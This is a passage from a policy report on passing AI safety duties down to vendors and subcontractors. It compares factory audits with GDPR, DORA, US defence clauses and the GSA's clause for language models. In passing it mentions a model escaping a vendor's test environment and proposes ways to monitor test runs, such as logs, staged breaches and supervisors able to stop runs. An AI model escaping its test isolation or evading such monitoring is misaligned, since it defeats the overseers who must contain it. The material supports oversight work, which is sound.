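| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
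| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

These effects are small next to the Gujarat result, partly because each row shows the effect of a single change. The study also had no second measurement of actual conditions, so a locked exit that every team overlooked would not appear in any of the 16,795 records. Some findings may also have been removed after the visit. Auditors told Human Rights Watch about requests to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails.

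The figures support having the buyer pay for the audit, but KiK's experience shows that this is not enough. A buyer with a deadline to meet may also prefer a clean report. The Gujarat auditors, by contrast, worked for neither the plant nor its customers.

### Inspecting a test environment or a labelling office

Nobody appears to have repeated either study on AI vendors, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The percentages therefore should not be carried over to AI work, but some of their causes are plainly present there too.

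| Finding from factories | Test environment | Labelling office |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors are milder when the supplier pays them | Likely to carry over | Likely to carry over |
| Random second checks make reports more honest | Carries over, and software can check every run | Carries over for hours and quotas, less easily for interviews |
| New auditors find more | Partly, since a newcomer needs time to learn the system | Likely to carry over |
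| A single visit can reveal lasting faults | Mostly fails, because the set-up can change with every job | Partly, because the rooms stay the same but the material changes |

The largest difference, shown in the last row, is how quickly conditions can change. A factory without a fire exit will still lack one a month later, while a vendor can rebuild a test environment in an afternoon. Irregular's jobs usually take up to 72 hours. A team running 72-hour jobs back to back would complete about 120 a year, and an annual inspector would see one of them. The yearly audits that Illinois will require of large developers could have the same weakness if they covered test set-ups.

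Logs fill much of this gap because a developer can check them from another continent while the test is running. A program can log every attempt to reach an outside address, whereas a factory inspector can't watch every fire door all year. Someone or something still has to read the logs, as the Irregular case showed when they went unread.

Logs also need a second check. A vendor can configure them badly or edit them, and they don't record connections that bypass the monitored route. The developer could pick a fifth of the jobs at random and have a separate firm test the isolation from inside the machine, much as the engineering colleges repeated the pollution readings. Duflo and colleagues mention a related idea from economic theory, in which the client secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A developer could do this by staging a breach in a test environment or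 by slipping a few examples with known faults into a batch of training data.

Software in a labelling office can record how long each person worked and how many violent passages they saw, but not whether they felt free to refuse a task or attend counselling. Auditors have to ask the workers about that, preferably away from the office and without a manager present. If the workers' confidentiality agreements include an exception for safety reports, it should cover these interviews too.

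An inspector can also visit the wrong place. The New York Times' *Fast and Flawed Inspections of Factories Abroad* describes inspectors who approved more than $2 million of goods for Walmart at a certified factory in China, unaware that workers had sewn them at another, uncertified factory. A data vendor could do the same by showing visitors a well-run office and sending the tasks to freelancers elsewhere. The developer has an advantage over Walmart because it can check where logins come from and compare their number with the number of desks.

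The Gujarat arrangement would be easiest to copy where several developers share a vendor, as four did with Irregular. They could pay into one fund, let an outside body choose the inspector, and receive the same report. The vendor could not pick a lenient inspector, and no single developer could quietly ask the inspector to remove a finding. The Gujarat plants that expected no penalty barely changed, even when their auditors reported truthfully, so each contract would still have to state what happens after a bad report, for example that testing stops until the vendor fixes the fault.

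## Flow-down required by law in data protection, banking and defence

In the contracts described so far, a safety duty reached a subcontractor only if every company above it chose to pass the duty on. Three sets of legal rules remove part of that choice: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for personal data, its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for the computer services that banks depend on, and a US procurement clause for sensitive military information. Lawmakers wrote these rules with other industries in mind, but all three can apply to AI vendors.

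### The GDPR's rules for subcontracting

The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. Thomas Helbing's *Processor (Article 28 GDPR)* compares the processor to the controller's outsourced IT department or back office. A developer that sends its users' conversations to a vendor for rating is normally the controller, and the vendor is its processor. If the vendor hires another company to do some of the rating, that company is a sub-processor.

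Under Article 28, the vendor needs the developer's written permission before it brings in a sub-processor. The permission can cover one named company or be general, in which case the vendor must tell the developer about each change in advance so that the developer can object. The vendor must impose on the sub-processor, by contract, "the same data protection obligations" as those in its own contract with the developer. According to *Article 28 Processor*, these must include giving the developer all the information needed to demonstrate compliance and allowing inspections by the developer or an auditor it appoints.

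If the sub-processor fails in its duties, the vendor remains fully liable to the developer. A vendor therefore can't argue, as the one in the Nairobi example might have, that it only promised to "instruct its personnel". Companies still commonly agree to cap claims between themselves, and the GDPR does not clearly forbid this.

A cap does not limit fines from regulators, who can fine a company up to 10 million euros or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 28. White & Case's *Chapter 11*, part of the law firm's guide to the GDPR, notes that regulators can also act directly against processors, whereas earlier EU law generally put duties only on controllers. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, fined a processor for the first time in March 2025. The software company Advanced had to pay £3.07 million because hackers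 had got into its health service systems through an account without multi-factor authentication. This was almost seven years after the GDPR took effect, so the British regulator has used this power sparingly.

### A labelling office outside Europe

Suppose a developer's Irish company sends European users' conversations to a vendor in the United States, and the vendor's Kenyan subsidiary labels them. The GDPR allows such transfers only if the European Commission has recognised the destination country's data protection as adequate or the Irish company has another legal basis, usually a set of standard contractual clauses that the Commission published in 2021. Companies can add to these clauses but may not contradict them.

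The standard clauses make an exception to privity by naming the people whose data is transferred as third-party beneficiaries. These people can enforce most of the important duties against both the company that exports the data and the one that receives it. The vendor's contract with its sub-processor must impose substantially the same duties and include these rights for individuals. The companies must also choose the law of an EU country that lets third parties enforce a contract. Irish law generally follows the privity rule, so Ireland made regulations in 2021 to let people enforce the clauses there.

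If a labeller in Nairobi posts a user's conversation about an illness online, the user can sue the Irish company instead of suing anyone in Kenya. The company is liable to the user for damage that the vendor or its sub-processor causes by breaching the user's rights under the clauses. A user who lives in France can sue in a French court, which is a considerable advantage because Kenya does not register judgments from any EU country. If the Irish company pays the user, it can then try to recover the money from the vendor.

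The clauses also require the vendor to write into its subcontract that, if the vendor becomes insolvent or disappears, the exporter may end the subcontract and order the sub-processor to erase or return the data. A developer could copy this term to recover model files from a test computer in Nairobi.

However, the clauses protect the people whose personal data is being labelled, but not the workers who label it. They do not limit how much violent text a worker reads in a day. The GDPR may protect a worker's passport scan if it applies to the company that holds the scan. It does not cover a rule that test computers must stay offline unless those computers hold personal data.

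### How far down the chain a developer must look

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data regulators, addressed long subcontracting chains in Opinion 22/2024, adopted in October 2024. It concluded that a controller should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, however low the risk. Each processor should supply these details without being asked and keep them up to date.

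The controller must also check that every sub-processor can meet its obligations. According to IAPP's *Controllers, processors and subprocessors in chains*, this duty applies at any level of risk, but the risk can affect how thorough the check must be. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* calls the EDPB's expectations relatively high. These expectations include a description of what each company does with the data and who is responsible for what.

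The board did not require controllers to read every subcontract. Mondaq's *Notable Developments in the Interpretation of Key GDPR Concepts* explains that a controller decides case by case whether it needs to review one to demonstrate compliance. The same approach applies when one sub-processor sends data to another abroad.

The opinion is guidance, but the regulators who impose the fines wrote it. A developer can still refuse to tell the public which labelling firms it uses, as several did in 2025, but if the work involves Europeans' personal data, it would struggle to justify telling a regulator that it doesn't know which firms they are.

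Crowdwork platforms are harder to fit into this scheme. A freelancer who works at the subsidiary's office under its direction would usually count as its staff, but one who labels data at home as an independent business may be a sub-processor. If a platform uses 1,000 such people, the developer would need all their names and addresses, which the platform may be reluctant to give to a client that could hire them directly. Removing the personal data before sending out the tasks would often be simpler, provided the removal works.

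A complete list of names also shows little about the work itself, such as the spreadsheet at Surge that Anthropic says it knew nothing about.

### Inspection rights over a bank's subcontractors

DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It is more specific than the GDPR about inspections. If an outside provider's computer service supports a "critical or important" function, the contract must give the financial firm, its appointed auditor and its regulator unrestricted rights to enter the provider's premises, inspect them and copy relevant documents. The parties can agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the provider's other clients.

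The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) extends these rights to subcontractors. It has been in force since 22 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532 supplementing DORA* (2025). Before signing, the bank must decide whether the provider may subcontract the service. It must check that the provider can identify its subcontractors and has the staff and money to monitor them. It must also assess whether anything would obstruct an inspection, such as the law of the country where the subcontractor works.

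The contract must then cover twelve points about subcontracting. Several of the rules would have helped the developer in the Nairobi example.

| Weakness in the Nairobi contracts | Rule for banks |
|---|---|
| The vendor's own subsidiary needed no approval | Even companies in the bank's own group count as subcontractors, so a vendor's subsidiary could hardly be exempt |
| The audit right covered only the vendor | Subcontractors must grant the bank and its regulator the same access, inspection and audit rights |
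| The developer might not hear of a new staffing firm | The provider must announce material changes and wait until the bank approves or the notice period ends without an objection |
| A breach of the consent clause led only to a claim for damages | The bank can end the contract if the provider goes ahead despite an objection |

The regulation places these duties on the bank, not on the subcontractor. If the subcontract omits the inspection right, the bank cannot demand entry and has failed to meet its own legal duty. It can't excuse itself by pointing to the provider's assessment of the subcontractor, so it has a strong reason to look at the subcontract before work begins.

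The European Commission and the EU's financial supervisory authorities disagreed over how far down the subcontracting chain a bank must look. The authorities drafted an article on monitoring the whole chain, but the Commission rejected it in January 2025 because it went beyond the powers DORA gave the authorities. The final text drops that article, though its introduction still calls it "essential" for banks to identify the overall chain where it may be long or complex. Banks should concentrate on subcontractors that "effectively underpin" the service, including any whose disruption would impair its security or continuity.

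This test probably excludes much AI work. If a bank relies on a developer's model to detect fraud, the cloud company that runs the model underpins the service. The office that labelled the training data a year earlier probably does not, because the model would keep working if the office closed. But flawed training data could make the model misbehave, as the experiments with insecure code showed, and the rules are less suited to hidden faults like this than to service breakdowns.

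There is little public evidence so far of how banks use their new rights over subcontractors. Regulators, however, can oversee the largest technology companies directly. In November 2025, the EU authorities designated 19 critical providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A designated provider that refuses to cooperate with an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

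### A defence clause that copies itself

US defence contracts give companies much less freedom over the wording. The standard clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), is part of the Defense Department's procurement rules (DFARS). It protects "covered defense information", which is sensitive but unclassified material such as engineering drawings with a military use. Contractors that keep this information on their own systems must follow NIST SP 800-171, a federal security standard with 110 requirements.

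Paragraph (m) of the clause requires the contractor to include the whole clause, "including this paragraph (m)", in any subcontract that involves covered information or support critical to military operations. The contractor must include it "without alteration, except to identify the parties". Each subcontractor therefore takes on the clause's other duties and must also copy the clause into any such subcontracts of its own. No company can replace these duties with "equivalent standards", which OpenAI's supplier code does allow.

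The clause also avoids the nine-day delay in the Nairobi example. A subcontractor that discovers a cyber incident must report it directly to the Defense Department through a website within 72 hours, then give the report number to the company above it as soon as practicable. It must also keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that investigators can examine them.

The 72 hours start when the contractor discovers an incident, so an unnoticed intrusion like the one at Irregular in January would not trigger the deadline. The clause also covers only incidents that affect the contractor's protected systems, the information on them or the contractor's critical support for operations. Like OpenAI's published security terms, it might not cover a model that escapes from a test and damages a third party's server.

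Contractors also have some discretion over which subcontracts need the clause. A rule in the Federal Register (2016) clarified that the clause applies only where the subcontractor needs covered information to do the work. The contractor judges whether the information is still sensitive in the form it passes on, and can ask the government if necessary. A contractor might sensibly remove the location and technical data from drone images before sending them to a labelling firm. It might also decide too readily that ordinary images need no protection, and the labelling firm would find it hard to object.

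### Certification and its suspension

Under the clause alone, the government relies largely on contractors' word that they meet the security standard. The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2020 to verify this. Level 1 covers basic protection and requires a self-assessment. Level 2 covers the full NIST standard and requires either a self-assessment or an inspection by an accredited outside firm, depending on the contract. Level 3 requires an inspection by government assessors.

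A Department of Defense rule (Federal Register, 2025) put the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) into the department's contracts. Phase 1, which requires self-assessments, began on 10 November 2025. Phase 2 would have added outside assessments a year later, but the department suspended it on 13 July 2026. During the suspension, the department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* allow officials to ask only for self-assessments, while the government continues to carry out selected assessments itself. MeriTalk reports that a memo of 3 September instructed contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts as well.

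The security clause remains in force, so contractors owe the same protection as before. The government has only suspended one way of checking that they provide it. On 27 October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems. No decision to restart Phase 2 appears to have been published by early December 2026.

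The department's main objection was the cost, but it also cited a shortage of assessors. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), published in March by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, had already urged the department to address external factors that could impede the programme. In September, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, made the broader criticism that "compliance doesn't equal security", describing compliance as a check at a single point in time.

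That criticism is fair, and it applies to a yearly factory inspection too. But a self-assessment is also a check at a single point in time, and the company doing it has the most to gain from a good result. The department seems aware of this. It asked companies whether their self-assessments had improved their security or were "performed only for compliance purposes", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government.

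More than half of those who answered the department's questions favoured a pause and some reform, which is unsurprising because many of them presumably pay for certification. The Cyber AB, the programme's accreditation body, has the opposite interest. It called the use of private assessors "the converse of bureaucracy" but supported cutting costs and duplicate paperwork.

### Settlements for false claims about security

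The government can also enforce the clause through the False Claims Act, which lets it recover three times its loss, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or causes someone else to submit one. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. A company that invoices the government while misrepresenting its security can be liable even if its systems are never breached. Because the law also covers those who cause a false claim, it can apply to a subcontractor that has no contract with the government.

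| Company | Date announced | Settlement | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Failure to meet security requirements in Army, Missile Defense Agency and NASA contracts |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2,042,518 | Failure to meet security requirements in a Defense Department contract |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Failure to meet security requirements and a false self-assessment score |

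The ILC case began with a whistleblower, according to Smoak (2026) in *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M to Settle Whistleblower-Originated*, published on the website of a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Starks (2026) reports in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet* that ILC did not admit liability and that its parent company said it had fixed the problems before settling. The Honeywell figure comes from the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026).

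The MORSECORP case bears directly on the suspension of outside assessments. In 2021, the company gave itself a score of 104 on a scale from minus 203 to 110. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was minus 142, but the company corrected the record only in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The case shows how large an error can go uncorrected when a company reports its own score, though one case that ended in a settlement does not show how accurate most self-assessments are.

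A whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf normally receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. For a $13 million settlement, that would be about $2 million to $3.9 million. The reward is a powerful incentive for employees, who often know that a security report is false long before an auditor does. The content moderators in the African survey, by contrast, mostly feared reprisal for speaking up.

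The False Claims Act protects government money, so it gives no remedy to a developer whose private vendor exaggerates its security. It could apply if a developer sold a model to the government and misstated how its vendors had handled protected information. The government's civilian contract clause for language models may create more duties of this kind.

### Microsoft's escorts

A strict rule can achieve little if the people who carry it out can't judge the work they handle. The Defense Department required people who handled its sensitive cloud data to be US citizens or permanent residents. In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for years to help maintain the department's cloud systems. The engineers had no direct access, so they sent instructions to "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, who entered the commands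 for them.

Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. Some were former soldiers who earned little more than the minimum wage, and one job advertisement offered $18 an hour. One escort told ProPublica that the team trusted that the engineers' work wasn't malicious but could not really tell. Microsoft said it followed government requirements, trained its escorts and had an internal process for reviewing requests.

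ProPublica reported no case of an engineer abusing the arrangement. But the citizenship rule was meant to keep foreign workers from controlling sensitive systems, and an escort who copies commands without understanding them does little to prevent this. Citizenship and a clearance are also much easier to verify on paper than the ability to recognise a harmful command.

ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft had submitted to the department mentioned escorted access but not that the engineers were in China. Within days of the first report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department had ended the practice, sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and demanded an outside audit. The department already had contractual power over Microsoft, but it acted only after journalists described how the work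 was done.

AI testing contracts can have the same fault. If a contract requires "human supervision" of every test run, a vendor could comply by assigning an untrained freelancer to watch the commands on a screen. A better term would set specific requirements for the supervisor: "The supervisor shall understand each type of command the model may use, watch no more than two runs at once, and be able to stop a run without asking anyone." Staging a breach would test both the supervisor and the software.

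### What the law adds to a private contract

| Regime | What companies must pass down | Who can act from outside the contract | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The same data protection duties | Data regulators and the people in the data | Fines and compensation |
| DORA | The same access, inspection and audit rights | Financial regulators | Measures against the bank, and daily penalties for designated providers |
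| US defence clause | The whole clause, unaltered | The Justice Department and whistleblowers | Triple damages and penalties under the False Claims Act |

The law's most valuable addition is an outsider with the power to act. Where only private contracts apply, a developer that would be embarrassed by a breach can agree with its vendor to keep quiet, and the freelancer can do little about it. A regulator has no contract to lose and can punish both the developer and the vendor. The staffing firm's liability cap also would not limit a fine or a whistleblower's lawsuit, though the money would not go to the developer to cover its loss.

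Fixed wording also saves negotiation. A small firm cannot bargain the defence clause down to "a secure environment", and a vendor with several defence clients finds the same text in each contract. But anything the wording omits is missing from every contract that uses it. None of the three regimes specifically requires a company to keep a model under test off the internet, or limits how much disturbing material a labeller must read.

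A developer can write the missing rules into its own contracts and copy the fixed wording and direct reporting, but it can't create a regulator by contract.

### What small suppliers pay

Compulsory duties are expensive for small firms. The US Small Business Administration estimates that each CMMC certification costs a small firm about $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), the agency says these costs have led many small contractors to leave defence work or consider leaving.

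The staffing firm in the Nairobi example earns $200,000 a year from the test work. If it faced similar costs, even the self-assessment would cost nearly two years of those fees, before it paid any testers. It would either raise its prices steeply or give up the contract.

The Defense Department's own estimate is much lower. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* cites a range of $104,670 to $117,768 for an outside assessment, which would affect about 76,000 businesses. The two estimates probably differ because the department's figure is for the assessment, while the Small Business Administration's seems to include the work of meeting the security standard. Contractors that hold covered information have had to meet that standard since the end of 2017, so some of the larger figure may be for work they should already have done.

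This also limits how much the suspension can save. By the Small Business Administration's figures, a firm that moves from an outside assessment to a self-assessment still pays about 65 percent of the original cost. Subsidies of the size under discussion would not change much either. Pillsbury mentions a proposed $50 million grant programme, which would cover the full cost of certification for only about 84 small firms.

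Keeping sensitive material off small suppliers' computers would be cheaper. The defence clause applies its security standard to systems that hold covered information, so a staffing firm whose testers work only on a client's machines may have no such system of its own. Similarly, a developer can host the labelling tool and the model and give each freelancer a limited login. The freelancer still needs training and clear instructions, but not a certified computer network.

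The EU's banking rules make allowances for a bank's size and risk, but not directly for those of its suppliers. A small supplier may still receive the same long questionnaire as a cloud company. If such demands drive small firms out, developers will depend on fewer and larger vendors, and a single fault can then affect many clients, as it did at Irregular. The banking rules also require banks to assess this danger by checking whether they rely too heavily on one provider or a small group of subcontractors.

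## The US government's contract clause for language models

Since 19 October 2026, the US government has had a procurement clause specifically for large language models. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies buy through. Companies that sell these models to the government must pass some of the clause's duties on to their suppliers.

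The contracting chain is longer in government purchasing than in a developer's own purchasing. An agency signs a contract with a prime contractor, often an integrator that builds a product on someone else's model. In that case, the model's developer is a supplier, and the developer's data vendors and testers are further down the chain. GSA tried two other ways of binding these companies before it settled on the current text.

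### March: the prime contractor answers for everyone

The first public version of the clause was GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft that companies could comment on until early April. It made the prime contractor responsible for every "service provider", meaning any entity, subcontractor or not, that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system" and is not a party to the government's contract.

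This is simpler than a flow-down clause because the government always has one company to pursue, but it could be harsh on that company. For example, if a 20-person consultancy builds an agency's chatbot on a large developer's model, and the developer trains its next model on the agency's questions, the consultancy would be in breach of its contract even though it could not see or stop the training.

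GSA also wrote that the clause would prevail over any conflicting terms of the contractor or service provider. Under the rule of privity, that provision could not bind a developer that had never agreed to it. The consultancy could therefore owe the government a duty to prevent training that its contract with the developer allowed.

Another provision would have overridden usage policies by barring the AI system from refusing an agency's request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", though GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model. Lawyers disagree about whether GSA removed this provision in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that it did. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list it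 among the provisions that stayed.

### June: four roles, four flow-down clauses

The second draft, published on 17 June, applied only where a language model processes "government data", which broadly means what the government puts into the model and what comes out. It replaced the single service provider with four roles, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) defines as follows:

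- An LLM developer designs, trains or makes available the underlying model.
- An LLM system operator hosts the model and runs it.
- An LLM system integrator selects the model and adapts it to a particular use, for example by writing its standing instructions or connecting it to a set of documents.
- An LLM service provider delivers the finished application to government users.

Each role had its own flow-down clause with duties suited to it, and a company with two roles received two clauses. The prime contractor had to sort its suppliers into the roles, a burden that Ramsden and Loring (2026) criticised in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*. GSA seems to have expected some confusion, since it asked commenters whether they understood how to implement the flow-down clauses.

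A prime contractor could also comply without changing its suppliers' contracts, by having suppliers attest that they have implemented the requirements. An attestation is easier to get than a new contract term, but it is weaker because it describes what a supplier has done and may not promise that the supplier will keep doing it. However, a supplier that signs a false attestation to help the prime contractor get paid might be liable to the government under the False Claims Act.

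### What the industry objected to

The main practical objection was that prime contractors cannot dictate terms to the companies that make the models. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft still made contractors ensure compliance by AI providers that might have no contract with the government and might not know they were supporting a government contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the draft was written as if contractors own and operate the model, when most only integrate or use it.

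This objection is strongest for small integrators. A developer with millions of customers on standard terms has little reason to negotiate special ones for a consultancy that brings in a few thousand dollars a month. The objection is weaker across the whole federal market, because if every prime contractor has to ask for the same clause, a developer that refuses may lose all of their government business. That gives the developer a reason to draw up one compliant contract and offer it to everyone. GSA's uniform wording therefore gives small firms some of the bargaining power they lack on their own.

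The clause was harder to apply to developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because an integrator may run such a model on its own servers without ever contacting the developer. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flow-down obligations for these developers unworkable and asked GSA to phase the clause in. In its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT asked GSA to exempt open-model developers that host nothing and to limit flow-down to reasonable and practicable steps.

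Nvidia proposed a different test. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

### The final text

GSA released the final text at the end of September. It drops the four roles and largely adopts Nvidia's test. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a subcontractor is now any firm that handles government data while working on the contract, whether the prime contractor or another subcontractor hired it.

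The prime contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, or operate and monitor AI. This requirement applies only when their work relates to a model that processes government data as part of what the government is buying.

An open-weight developer that only posts its model online no longer meets the first condition. But a developer that hosts its model and receives an agency's questions does meet it, so the prime contractor still has to get that developer's agreement.

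GSA also now requires only "best efforts" from the prime contractor in vetting and overseeing its subcontractors. The contractor shows compliance through flow-down clauses, attestations and records of its checks. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that if another company controls when a model is withdrawn, the contractor has five business days to pass on that company's notice and must make best efforts to provide the model's successor. An integrator can do both without any power over the developer.

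The June draft did not specify how much a contractor might have to pay for decommissioning a model after the government terminates the contract for cause. GSA has now capped the amount at 25 percent of the affected order's value, so the contractor would pay at most $500,000 on a $2 million order.

PSC did not get its phased introduction. The clause became mandatory for new contracts three weeks after GSA released it.

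Outsiders have to infer most of GSA's reasons from the changes. GSA (2026) announced in the spring that it would consider comments on the March draft but issue no formal response. In October a spokesperson said only that the agency was working to reduce duplicate burdens, clarify obligations and make the clause commercially workable. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but told FedScoop that several areas could still keep technology companies out of the public sector (Will, 2026).

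### The duties and the companies they concern

The table matches the main duties to the June roles. The duties differ in who can carry them out, so the last column is inferred from the role definitions.

| Duty | Main requirement | Role it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data use | No training or improving models for others with government data (both drafts) | Any of the four that receives the data |
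| Incident notice | Report within 72 hours of discovery (both drafts) | Operator, whose systems hold the data |
| Foreign control | Use models under US control as far as possible (June draft) | Developer and operator |
| Documentation | Supply test methods and system documents on request (March draft) | Developer, which has most of the information |
| Trade secrets | No duty to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets (June draft) | Developer, which has most to protect |

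The limits on data use are the strictest. Both drafts banned suppliers from using government data to train or improve models, including models that third parties operate. The June draft added a ban on transferring the data to anyone who was not authorised or had not accepted the applicable requirements. If a subcontract lacks the flow-down clause, sending data to that subcontractor could therefore be a breach, so the prime contractor has a reason to check the subcontract first.

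The ban on training probably survives in the final text, because GSA later defined more precisely which records it protects. These include records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works, even if the pattern emerges only from many records together. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, had suggested a similar test at a public session in July.

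The March draft required "the Contractor or Service Provider" to report incidents to both the cybersecurity agency CISA and the official in charge of the contract. Pullin and colleagues report that the 72-hour rule was unchanged in June. Letting either company report could avoid the delay of passing news through each contract in turn, but it also lets each company assume that the other has reported. GSA should name one of them or, as the defence clause does, require both to report.

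The prime contractor also has to report its suppliers' failures. The June draft required it to report any known failure to follow the clause, and to do so within 72 hours. The final text requires notice only of a "material violation", so the government may never learn of a supplier's minor lapse.

GSA moved from a ban on all foreign components in March to a preference in June for models that US companies develop, manage and operate. The June draft still excluded core components controlled by adversary governments. In the final text, prime contractors need not pass the foreign-control rules down to open-source components or to fully open models, whose developers publish the code and data as well as the weights. The exception does not cover open-weight models. It is unclear how the rule works for an open-weight developer that never handles government data, because that developer is not a subcontractor.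 The prime contractor would probably have to check the model's origin itself.

Documentation requirements conflict with trade secret protection, as they did when METR reviewed Anthropic's work. In March, GSA asked for existing commercial documents, including those on known limitations and bias-testing methods, and promised to keep them confidential. In June, it added that contractors did not have to hand over model weights, source code or trade secrets. The final text still lets the government request some testing methods, and for AI agents it requires a summary of recorded intermediate steps.

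The government may also run its own automated benchmarks on the model as its employees use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. This right does not depend on any supplier's honesty, so it solves part of the problem that factory auditors face. But benchmarks measure how the model answers, so they cannot show whether a subcontractor kept a copy of the agency's files.

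### Three firms tested against the clause

Suppose a US integrator wins a contract to build a chatbot that answers questions about federal benefits, and three outside firms are involved.

| Firm | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan company that fine-tunes the model on the agency's files | Uncertain, but the foreign-component ban would probably exclude its work | Inside, probably as an integrator | Inside |
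| Red-teaming firm that sees no government data | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Evaluator that the developer hired before any sale | Outside | Outside | Outside |

#### The offshore fine-tuning company

The integrator sends the Kenyan company 10,000 past enquiries from the public and asks it to fine-tune the model on them. The company fits the June definition of an integrator because it adapts a model to a particular use, and Letson and colleagues mention fine-tuning providers among the firms that could receive obligations. The final text requires the integrator to pass the clause on to the company because the company handles government data and its task is AI development.

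The result is the same if the integrator hires an American vendor that then hires the Kenyan company, because the definition includes firms that supply another subcontractor. A staffing firm whose workers read the enquiries could also qualify. Covering these firms is the clause's main advantage over the private contracts in earlier sections, in which a duty often stopped at the first or second company.

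The Kenyan company might still be unable to do the job. The March draft prohibited moving government data outside agreed premises without the agency's written consent, and Letson and colleagues report that the June draft kept this rule. The June draft also required automated processing "without human content review". Fine-tuning vendors generally employ people to read and rate text, so this would rule out much of their usual work. The final text lets suppliers of hosting, support, security, maintenance and similar services access government data only as far as the contract makes it necessary. A fine-tuning company would want the agency to confirm in writing that it qualifies as such a supplier.

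If the work goes ahead, everything must be deleted at the end, and the contractor must document the deletion. Zava quotes the final text as covering "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", along with copies and backups. The integrator therefore needs a record from Nairobi that lists the fine-tuned model as well as the original files.

The answer could change if the Kenyan workers wrote 10,000 imaginary enquiries and never saw real ones, because the company would then seem to handle no government data. But the March draft defined government data to include material "created for" the government, which might cover examples written for an agency's chatbot. The integrator should settle this with the agency before work starts, because the flow-down depends on it.

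#### The red-teaming firm

Before launch, the integrator hires a firm to pose as members of the public and try to make the chatbot give dangerous or illegal advice. The firm sees no government data, so it is not a subcontractor under the final definition. It also did not fit any of the June roles, because it does not make, host, adapt or deliver the model.

A red-teaming subcontractor may see government data even if the agency supplies none. Both drafts of the clause counted content that the model generates in performing the contract as government data. If the red-teaming is part of that performance, the chatbot's answers to the attacks could count.

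The firm's task could still put it outside the clause. GSA based the June roles on a risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. That framework treats testing and evaluation as separate from design, development, deployment and operation, and the final clause mentions only those four. A firm that watches the chatbot after launch might count as monitoring it, but one that attacks it for two weeks before launch probably does not.

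The red-teaming firm may finish its work with a list of attacks that work against a government chatbot. The clause would not require the firm to keep that list secret or report losing it, so the integrator has to put those duties into its own contract with the firm.

#### The evaluator hired before any sale

Months earlier, the model's developer paid an evaluator to measure whether the model could hack into computers. No government contract or government data existed then, so the evaluator was not supplying anything in connection with a government contract. Irregular's tests of unreleased models would fall outside the clause for the same reason.

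The evaluator's findings might reach the agency later if the developer includes them in the documents it gives the integrator. The agency can ask the prime contractor for documentation, but the prime contractor may never have seen the full evaluation. The developer could also call the details a trade secret.

The evaluator meets the data condition if it returns after the sale to test the chatbot with real conversations from the agency. Whether it must accept the clause would again depend on whether its testing counts as monitoring.

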